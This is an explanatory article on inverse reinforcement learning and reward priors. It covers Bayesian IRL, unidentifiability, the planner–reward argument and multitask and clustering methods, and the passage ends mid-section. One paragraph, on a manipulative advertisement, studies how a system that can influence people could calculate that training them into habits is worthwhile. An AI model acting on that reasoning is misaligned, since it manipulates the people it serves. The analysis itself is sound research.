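# Reward priors from related tasks and pretrained models

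## Why demonstrations need information from outside

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that scores outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. For many tasks, nobody can write this rule. A taxi driver can choose a good route without being able to state how many seconds of delay she would accept to avoid a hard left turn, so researchers try to infer the trade-off from her driving. Before the problem had this name, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the cost function from an optimal controller, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*).

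Many different aims fit the same behaviour, so an observer who settles on one of them uses information beyond that behaviour. This information is, in a broad sense, a prior. It can come from demonstrations of related tasks or from pretrained models, meaning language or vision-language models already trained on large bodies of text and images.

### Rewards, demonstrations and Bayes' rule

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (for a robot, the positions of the arm and of everything around it), a set of actions, and transition probabilities that give the chance of reaching each next state after each action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R assigns each state or action a number that measures how good it is for the person whose aims the observer wants to infer. The return of a trajectory is the discounted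 sum of its rewards, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions by someone doing the task. In the standard problem, the observer knows all of this except R.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the demonstrations D as evidence for updating a probability distribution over reward functions:

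P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of each reward function before observing the demonstrations. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward. P(D) is the same for every R, so it doesn't affect how two reward functions compare.

Computing a likelihood requires a model of how people act on their aims. The usual model is noisy rationality, in which people choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better actions more often.

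P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally under R. The sum runs over all available actions b. β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If one of two actions has a Q-value one unit higher, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 about 95% of the time. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps.

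A second form works on entire trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the probability of a trajectory τ proportional to its exponentiated return:

P(τ | R) = exp(return of τ under R) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. The derivation starts from features of a trajectory, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrators' average feature counts. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one with no preferences beyond those counts, and that distribution has this exponential form. The formula is exact when each action has one fixed outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities to get an approximation, which assumes that randomness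 has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The two likelihoods can assign different probabilities to the same route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turning. The trajectory form gives each route a probability of one third. In the action form, the driver first picks between two equally good turnings, so the route with its own first turning gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. On GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the trajectory form predicted routes that overlapped with the real ones for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action form. The gap is small, and both forms remain in use.

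### A mug, a laptop and three explanations

In an invented example, similar to the robot task in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), someone guides a robot arm by hand as it carries a mug across a desk. A laptop lies in the direct path, and a colleague sits to one side. The mug curves around the laptop and passes close to the colleague.

Three reward functions would explain this: "avoid the laptop", "stay near the person" and "prefer curves". Suppose each gives the observed path the same likelihood, 0.2. The observer's priors for them are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, perhaps because she knows that spilled coffee can damage a laptop. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by 0.2 and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 again. The posterior equals the prior, so her 70% confidence in "avoid the laptop" comes entirely from what she believed before the demonstration.

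Now somebody moves the laptop to the far end of the desk, and the person guiding the arm takes the mug straight across. We would expect a straight path from someone who had been avoiding the laptop, so its likelihood under that explanation is 0.4. Someone who wanted the mug near the colleague, or who liked curves, would probably have bent the path again, so the likelihood is 0.1 under each of those explanations. Demonstrations from different environments are independent given the reward, so their likelihoods multiply, as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states for this case. The posterior from the earlier demonstration can therefore be used as the prior for this one.

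| Hypothesis | Before the second demonstration | Likelihood | Product | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.280 | 0.90 |
| Stay near the person | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Prefer curves | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

The prior still affects the probabilities in the last column. "Stay near the person" remains five times as probable as "prefer curves", as it was at the start, because neither demonstration favors one over the other. A bad prior would have badly misled the observer. An observer who began with 0.05 on the laptop, 0.70 on the person and 0.25 on curves would still put 0.61 on the person after the same two demonstrations.

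### What a new setting can settle

Moving the laptop worked because the three hypotheses made the same predictions only because of where the objects happened to be. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this experimental unidentifiability, meaning ambiguity that comes from the experiment and that a different experiment can remove. In their example, an agent on a grid with walls always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x has any reward, or perhaps another square y has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls distinguishes these two explanations. Another arrangement, with x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, shows how much the agent values x relative to y.

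Amin and Singh also measured how accurately a standard IRL method can infer rewards from demonstrations in a single environment. They used simulated 10-by-10 grids in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 environments, one at a time, with many settings of the method. Even with the best combination of environment and settings, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

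There is a general reason for such gaps, apart from unlucky walls. What a person does in a given state depends on how the actions there compare in the long run, and an observer cannot tell from one environment how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much lies in where it leads. Cao and colleagues made this exact for a close relative of the noisy-rationality model. Take any policy π in which every action has some chance, and pick any number v(s) you like for each state. Then there is exactly one reward function that produces π and has those numbers as its long-run values:

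R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

λ sets the amount of noise and is roughly the inverse of β. Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward function has 400 entries, but the policy has only 300 independent numbers because the four probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per state, however long the observer watches.

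Cao and colleagues then show that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. Whether two environments differ enough was hard to check until *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test based on the rank of a matrix built from both environments' transition probabilities.

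Other ambiguities remain however the setting changes. Adding 10 to the reward of every state changes nobody's choices, because the bonus arrives whatever one does. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They also apply the term to multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which only changes the unit, and to a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal. If the demonstrator is assumed to be noisily rational, a constant reward predicts random behaviour, so purposeful behaviour is evidence against it. An observer who knows β can also infer the scale of the rewards, because larger differences in reward lead to fewer mistakes. If she must estimate β as well, the scale stays ambiguous, because doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged.

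A less obvious case is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, which no later action can affect. The best policy therefore stays the best in every environment with the same discount factor, so demonstrations in a new one will not reveal the difference. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they assume the reward depends only on the state and action, not on the next state. How much ambiguity is permanent therefore depends partly on which variables the observer allows in the reward.

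Rolland and colleagues add a case that no number of demonstrators can resolve, in which part of the state, such as the weather or customer demand, evolves on its own. Someone who loves sunshine cannot cause it, so she acts exactly like someone who does not care about it.

Does any of this matter? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, answer that it depends on the use. Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. By that standard the added constant is harmless everywhere, and so is the love of sunshine for as long as the weather stays out of reach. (An ambiguity between a person's aims and her mistakes is not so easily dismissed. It does not appear here only because the likelihood takes a model of human error as given.)

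Ambiguity that demonstrations in a new setting would have removed is more dangerous, because a robot may meet that setting before any demonstrator does. Skalse and colleagues show how severe this problem can be when the reward depends on the state that follows an action. If the robot moves to an environment where some actions have different consequences, a reward function that fits the original demonstrations perfectly can still assign any values to those actions. The theorem depends on this form of reward, but the same problem arises without it in the mug example. A robot that has learned "stay near the person" from the first demonstration will behave well until the laptop and the person trade places.

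The obvious remedy is to collect more demonstrations in more settings. In Amin and Singh's most favourable case, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but that case lets the experimenter impose any transition probabilities. Real demonstrations are harder to collect. In *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot that opens doors, since nobody will record a demonstration for every type of doorknob. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) names two causes of uncertainty about rewards: many rewards fit even unlimited data, and the data are limited. A prior has to make up for both. It should matter less as more demonstrations arrive, but if two rewards predict the same behaviour in every setting, the ratio between their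 probabilities stays where the prior set it.

### Where outside information enters

Every IRL method that returns a single answer favours some rewards over others, whether or not its designers wrote that preference down. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an influential earlier algorithm, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, gives the same answer as Bayesian IRL with a prior that favours rewards near zero, at least when the demonstrator is optimal and the observer sees the full policy. It is therefore useful to ask where a method's preference enters and what it is based on. Information from related tasks or pretrained models can enter at four places.

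**Probabilities over hypotheses.** These are the prior in the strict sense, like the 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in the mug example. Ramachandran and Amir wrote theirs by hand. For a planning problem with a few goals, they suggested a distribution in which each state's reward is probably very high or very low. For adventure games, they used one that correlates the rewards of similar states, reasoning that a locked door hardly matters to a player who is picking up the treasure. A designer could instead estimate the probabilities from what people wanted in related tasks, or ask a language model for them.

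Training a neural network reward function starts from initial parameters and adjusts them step by step to fit the demonstrations. With few demonstrations and few steps, the result stays close to where it began. Xu and colleagues use other tasks to choose initial parameters from which a short training run on a new task produces a reward that also fits demonstrations held back from that run. They measure the fit with the maximum-entropy likelihood, but they never write down a prior probability for each reward function. Instead, they call the initial parameters a prior because they make rewards within a few training steps easier to reach than distant ones.

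The designer can restrict what the reward may depend on. If it may depend only on the distances to the laptop and to the person, "prefer curves" is ruled out before the first demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues restricted the reward in this way for their taxi data by describing every route with 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the smaller the set of features, the easier it is to identify the reward. But a hypothesis left out has probability zero, and no demonstration can raise that probability.

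A robot can use a vision-language model's score directly as its reward. The model rates how well each camera image matches a sentence such as "the mug is on the far side of the desk, away from the laptop", and the robot learns to maximise the rating. The reward then comes entirely from outside information. With no likelihood and possibly no demonstrations, a wrong score stays wrong unless the designer adds another way to correct it.

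## What behaviour alone cannot settle

In the mug example, the observer assumed that the person guiding the arm was noisily rational. But people err in regular ways that random noise does not describe, such as planning too few steps ahead, acting on false beliefs, or overpaying because of a number they have just heard. An observer who treats a repeated mistake as noise will eventually conclude that the person wants the result. If she doesn't know how the person errs, she has to infer both that and what the person wants from the same behaviour.

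### Planner–reward pairs

The second unknown is the planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). It contains all of a person's skill and biases in turning aims into actions. The observer sees only the policy π, and a planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with that policy if p(R) = π.

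Suppose the person at the desk can carry the mug only around the laptop (A) or over it (B). She always goes around. At least three pairs fit this behaviour.

| Pair | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants A and plans well | 1 | 0 | Pick the action with the higher reward | A |
| Wants B and plans perversely | 0 | 1 | Pick the action with the lower reward | A |
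| Wants nothing and always does A | 0 | 0 | Pick A whatever the rewards are | A |

The choice between them matters as soon as a robot acts on the inferred reward. If the robot concludes that she wants A and plans well, it carries the mug around the laptop, but if it concludes that she wants B and plans perversely, it carries the coffee over the keyboard because it interprets her past behaviour as a repeated failure to do what she wanted.

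To compute the likelihood of a reward, the observer must now average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) × P(p)

An observer might start out thinking that a person is equally likely to want A or B. She might also give a probability of 0.90 to the person planning well, 0.05 to planning perversely and 0.05 to always doing A. The policy "always A" then has probability 0.95 if the person wants A and 0.10 if the person wants B, so the posterior for wanting A is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90. If the observer had instead given 0.90 to planning perversely and 0.05 to planning well, the same behaviour would have given a posterior of about 0.10. A hundred more demonstrations would change neither figure, because each of these planners does the same thing every time.

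Moving the laptop doesn't help either. Someone who wants to spare the laptop and plans well will now go straight across, and so will someone who wants to soak it and plans perversely. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to the two that Amin and Singh described. A second environment could remove most of the ambiguity in the case Cao and colleagues studied, where the observer knows how the person errs.

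An observer who knows the reward can also use behaviour to infer beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a match, whose reward an observer can take to be 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The player's choices are then evidence about what she believes. An observer could likewise learn a demonstrator's errors from tasks with known rewards, provided the demonstrator makes the same errors in tasks where the reward is unknown.

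### The argument from simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state, so further demonstrations could teach her nothing. Their first theorem shows that even then, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward and any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy.

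They then use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to ask how badly a robot could do because of this ignorance. Regret is the difference between the return of the best policy and the return of the policy actually followed. If any reward function might be the true one, then whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half the maximum under some reward function. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards between −1 and 1. If the robot picks an action worth −1 when the other is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it expects 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1, and no other policy can guarantee a lower regret. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that such a reward function is likely.

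Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that an observer cannot overcome this theorem by preferring simple hypotheses. Such a preference is usually enough to overcome theorems of this kind, and "wants B and plans perversely" does look contrived. In their three-step argument, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object.

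1. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for the pair is almost a program for the policy.
2. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, meaning one that fits the behaviour while explaining nothing. One such pair combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that just follows the policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of that reward and that planner gives one more.
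3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair that fits.

Noisy rationality also allows a reward for doing whatever the agent does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability fits any behaviour perfectly.

A similar argument applies to the perverse planner. If we negate both the planner and the reward in the pair we would endorse as a fair account of someone's aims and failings, the new pair fits the same behaviour and is about as simple, but its reward is exactly the opposite.

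The proofs of these results assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the extra instructions are short, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The result fails in a language designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the pair we would endorse, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that the result still holds if complexity includes running time, at least when planners have access to the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs above, but probably not mixtures that use one of these pairs in some states and another in the rest.

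The remaining step is the claim that the pair we would endorse is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative. An acceptable account of a person has to give the strength of her biases as well as list them. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences for every situation.

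Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a betting puzzle called the Allais paradox, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of someone's errors therefore contains information about whoever wrote it. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an indication, but not proof, that no such theory exists.

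### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some prior beliefs, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and define them as beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Armstrong's follow-up essay *Normative assumptions: regret* defines a normative assumption more technically, as one that distinguishes between two pairs that lead to the same policy. Such an assumption adjusts the prior over pairs, and since no observation can confirm it, it becomes part of the definition of the person's reward.

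Noisy rationality is such an assumption, though Armstrong and Mindermann consider it too strong because it leaves out bias. Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet she plans rationally in both cases and differs only in how she estimates Bob's hand.

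Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining the program Alice runs to make her decision. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. This requires assuming that the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. In a footnote, Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way is already making many normative assumptions.

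In another example from the paper, a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. Either she now wants the product and is acting rationally, or her wants haven't changed and the advertisement has made her act against them. Both explanations predict the purchase. Because of this ambiguity, a system that can influence people may calculate that doing so is worthwhile, even if it assigns the first explanation a very low probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving her alone is worth 10 to her, while training her into a habit is worth 100 if the habit reflects what she really wants and 9.5 if it doesn't. If the probability that it does is 1%, the expected value of the habit is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the system interferes.

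### Whether simplicity might suffice after all

Armstrong later argued more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, even her behaviour in every possible situation. The extra information has to come from normative assumptions. In the two-action example, the policy is just "A", which isn't enough to identify which of the three pairs produced it.

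Daniel Kokotajlo has objected that this does not make the endorsed pair more complex in the relevant sense. A program that prints the first million square numbers specifies how to calculate them, which the printed list does not, yet the program is far shorter. Similarly, the endorsed pair might be the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. The degenerate pairs must also generate the policy. If the shortest way to do that uses the endorsed pair, they have to include that pair and add their own instructions, which makes them slightly longer.

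Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs are all consistent with this possibility. They show that the pairs' lengths are close, but a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit halves the probability of a hypothesis, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable.

Kokotajlo also argued that the reasoning proves too much, since it would equally stop simplicity from finding the laws of physics. A theory in which the universe's initial conditions contain its entire history and the laws do nothing would fit every observation. Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, so any split into laws and conditions that predicts them correctly will do, whereas anyone who wants to serve a person needs to know the reward itself. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the right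 split, to work out what would have happened under other conditions. That seems correct, but the comparison still fails because physicists can observe the same laws operating from many starting conditions, while nobody can give a person's planner a different reward and observe what it does, except in tasks with known rewards.

Armstrong's better reply is that the endorsed pair can compute a bias function as well as the policy. This function measures how far the person falls short of her own aims in each situation. It has the same value everywhere for a degenerate pair but is enormously detailed for the endorsed pair. A program for the endorsed pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that generates both the behaviour and the biases. It can be about as short as a program for the behaviour alone only if there is a simple way to get the biases from the behaviour, and nobody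 has found one. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the answer, because if the endorsed pair is the shortest way to generate the behaviour, then a simple way to get the biases exists. Armstrong accepted that one might exist, but said the claim needs support.

The dispute is therefore about the conjecture, the one step that Armstrong and Mindermann never claimed to have proved. Kokotajlo is right that their three arguments leave it open. Failing to find a simple route from behaviour to biases is weak evidence that none exists, since a short program can be extremely hard to find. But he gives no positive reason to think that the endorsed pair is the shortest, and he says that simplicity is probably not enough. The outcome changes little for someone building a prior, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In practice, "the simplest explanation" means the simplest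 one among the planners and rewards that a designer has chosen to consider, and that choice already contains normative assumptions.

There is a deeper disagreement about whether preferences are facts that simplicity could help identify. A reader suggested to Armstrong that simplicity might at least distinguish a real person who competently pursues something good from one who incompetently pursues something bad. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that having a preference is an interpretation we place on someone, not a fact about the world. It feels like a fact because people share an inborn ability to read one another. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of thunder for the same reason, though Thor is far harder to specify than electromagnetism. On Armstrong's account, a machine without this ability could watch every video feed on Earth, conclude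 that humans are fully rational, and not be wrong. This claim goes further than the theorems. If wanting something corresponds to an identifiable process in the brain, as it does in Alice's poker programs, evidence from inside the head could still help show what someone wants, though somebody would first have to decide which processes count as wanting.

### What has to come from outside

An observer who does not know in advance how people err needs answers to three questions that behaviour cannot supply.

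1. **Which aims are plausible?** The demonstrations do not rule out a wish to soak the laptop, so a prior has to make it improbable. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017) suggests one belief that people seem to rely on here. They see themselves as having a few complex emotions and preferences, and dismiss small isolated ones as quirks.

2. **What counts as an error?** The same essay imagines buyers whose offers for a product shift for three different reasons. If an irrelevant number moves the offer, nearly everyone calls this a bias. If the seller's insults or compliments move it, the case is less clear. If the insults and the sale are also broadcast to the world, paying less seems perfectly rational. The change in behaviour is the same each time, and only a view about what ought to matter to people separates the cases. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning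 human preferences*, adds that the effect of an irrelevant number is formally very close to a matter of taste. A few labelled examples of biases might therefore not be enough to teach a system the difference.

3. **Which of a person's own statements should the observer trust?** In *Normative assumptions: regret*, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says he is happy with the sword or unhappy with the phone. An observer who trusts these statements learns that he prefers the sword. She still can't conclude that he is rational, since he might want to lie about his preference and be hopeless at lying. Context matters too, because people praise a present differently in private and in front of the relative who gave it. Asking them whether they meant it produces more statements of uncertain sincerity. In extreme and unfamiliar situations, what people do, what they say they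 want and what they regret could all point in different directions, as *Why we need a theory of human values* warns.

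## Estimating a shared reward distribution from several tasks

What people wanted in similar tasks gives an observer some idea of which aims are plausible. Suppose a robot has carried mugs in a dozen homes and now starts work in another. It could learn only from the new owner's demonstrations, or it could assume that she wants exactly what the earlier owners wanted. Hierarchical Bayesian inference is a compromise in which the data determine how much the earlier homes count.

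### A distribution over people's aims

The observer assumes that the reward for each task m, R_m, comes from a common distribution with parameters φ, such as a mean and a variance. She doesn't know φ either, so she gives it a prior of its own, called a hyperprior, and infers φ and all the rewards together:

P(φ, R_1, …, R_M | D_1, …, D_M) ∝ P(φ) × Π_m P(D_m | R_m) × P(R_m | φ)

D_m stands for the demonstrations of task m, and the product runs over all M tasks. Demonstrations in one home affect the inferred reward in another only through φ. The updated distribution over φ then gives the prior for a new task.

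In an invented example, the reward has one unknown weight, for keeping drinks away from electronics, and all distributions are normal. The estimates from the earlier homes average 2.0 and have a variance of 1.25. If each estimate has an error variance of 1.0, the remaining 0.25 reflects real differences between owners. The prior for a new owner therefore has mean 2.0 and variance 0.25.

One demonstration in the new home suggests a weight of 0.5, with variance 1.0. Bayes' rule averages the two numbers, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

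(2.0/0.25 + 0.5/1.0) / (1/0.25 + 1/1.0) = 8.5/5 = 1.7

Ten such demonstrations, averaging 0.5, would reduce the variance of the data to 0.1, and the posterior mean would fall to about 0.93.

Statisticians call this pull towards the group shrinkage. Across all owners, it reduces the average squared error after one demonstration from 1.0 to 0.2. But for an owner whose true weight is 0.5, it raises the error from 1.0 to about 1.5. The prior makes the estimate worse for about one owner in 70, whose weights are the furthest from the mean. The robot can't identify these owners from one demonstration, because a typical owner could easily have given the same one by accident.

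*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) applies this procedure to whole reward functions. The tasks can be different jobs done by one person or the same job attempted by different people. The algorithm draws many candidate values of φ, and from each candidate it draws a reward function and a noise level for every task. It then weights each candidate by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations together.

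In one experiment they simulated 20 tasks with one 50-step demonstration each, and compared the hierarchical method with one that assumes a single reward behind all the tasks. Both methods produced policies that beat the noisy demonstrators, but the hierarchical method's policies were better. As the number of tasks grew, the hierarchical method improved and the single-reward method slowly got worse. The conditions were favourable, since the simulated rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy that the method assumes, and the demonstrators were noisily rational.

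### When people fall into groups

A common mean may describe nobody. If half the owners want a weight of 3.5 and half want 0.5, a prior centred tightly on 2.0 is wrong for all of them. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, instead sorted unlabelled demonstrations into groups, each with its own reward. The designer chooses the maximum number of groups and the features that the rewards may depend on. Starting from random rewards, the algorithm repeats two steps:

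1. Calculate the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group, given the group's current reward and size.
2. Refit each group's reward, counting every demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging there.

The test used 12 paths across a small grid with puddles. Five came from an expert who avoided the puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The algorithm could use up to five groups, but it found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. It split ambiguous paths between the groups, which is sensible because someone who ignores puddles may still miss them by chance.

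In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, such as avoiding collisions or hitting every car. Using the groups to interpret a new drive worked better than learning from that drive alone or treating all the drives as the work of one driver.

However, the new driver must belong to one of the existing groups, so any aim not found in those groups has a prior probability of zero. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed this restriction with a Dirichlet process, a prior that leaves the number of groups open. The prior probability that a new demonstration joins an existing group is proportional to the group's size, and the prior probability that it starts a new group is proportional to a constant α.

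Suppose ten earlier demonstrations form groups of seven and three, and α is 1. The prior probabilities for the next demonstration are 7/11 and 3/11 for the existing groups and 1/11 for a new group. If the demonstration has a likelihood of 0.01 under each existing reward and an average likelihood of 0.1 under newly drawn rewards, the posterior probabilities are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50. An unusual person can therefore be assigned a new reward if her behaviour is distinctive enough, even though the prior favours the existing groups.

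Choi and Kim compared the two approaches on a simulated highway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. They measured how much return a car loses by planning with the inferred reward instead of the true one.

| Method | Average loss on the original drives | Loss on a new drive |
|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each drive | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| At most three groups | 4.53 | 4.14 |
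| At most six groups | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform base prior | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal base prior | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did worst when its number of groups was capped at the true number of styles. It often settled on a poor grouping and found only 2.2 groups on average. Sharing data between the wrong people was much worse than not sharing it. In another of Choi and Kim's experiments, on a grid, neither method beat separate inference when each person gave few demonstrations, because there was too little data to form good groups.

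A method can group demonstrations correctly and still infer the wrong rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented the Dirichlet process method on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects. With two types of demonstrator, it sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly. But after rescaling to length one, the inferred reward weights were on average 1.355 away from the true ones, nearly as far apart as perpendicular vectors, which would be 1.414 apart. A baseline that fitted one reward to all demonstrators had a smaller error of 1.194.

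With three types, the grouping scored 0.58 on one grid and 0.48 on another (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The first grid happened to have no blue objects, so a demonstrator who loved blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and her paths overlapped with those of a demonstrator who loved black. The second grid had all the relevant colours, but the paths still overlapped too much.

Both clustering methods also assume that a person's aim stays fixed throughout a demonstration. Xu and colleagues distinguish their gradient-based meta-learning from all of these methods because they train it to learn new tasks quickly, not to explain the training tasks. The difference is one of emphasis, since both Babeş-Vroman and colleagues and Choi and Kim also tested their methods on new demonstrations.

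### Putting rewards in the same units

Averaging rewards across homes makes sense only if they are on the same scale. Suppose an observer infers weights of 2 for the laptop and 1 for the colleague in one home, with β = 1, and weights of 20 and 10 in another, with β = 0.1. The two owners behave identically. But if she pools the weights, she gets an average laptop weight of 11 with a large variance, and can infer almost nothing about the next owner from the resulting prior.

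Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf require the rewards of all states to be non-negative and sum to one, which they say clearly separates the reward from the noise level. But the separation is incomplete. For example, a person with β = 1 and rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 for two states behaves exactly like a person with β = 3 and rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. The second pair of rewards comes from dividing the first by three and adding 1/3, and it also sums to one. Fixing the lowest reward at 0 and the highest at 1 would remove this ambiguity, but any such rule makes everyone's strongest preference equally strong, including that of an owner who hardly cares where the mug goes.

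Rewards also have to refer to the same things in every task. A reward for square 37 of one floor plan can't be applied to a home with another layout, while a weight on distance from the laptop can carry over. The clustering methods use shared features for this reason. A small set of features usually also rules out potential-based shaping, because the shaping terms can't be written with those features.

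Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to place similar trajectories close together, group them by similarity, and only then learn a separate reward for each group, so they never have to compare rewards. Their method beat an earlier neural-network method without needing to know the number of groups. It also works in continuous spaces, where Bayesian methods need a lot of computation. But similar behaviour is an imperfect guide to similar aims. For example, the owner who wants to spare the laptop takes a curved path when the laptop is in the way and a straight one otherwise.

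### Sharing the demonstrator's errors

People with different aims might still make mistakes in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a person's aims and their way of making mistakes cannot both be learned from behaviour alone, so learning both requires a further assumption. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both sets include the assumption that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments.

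They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The algorithm makes this policy match the demonstrator's by adjusting the network when the reward is known, or the reward when the network is fixed.

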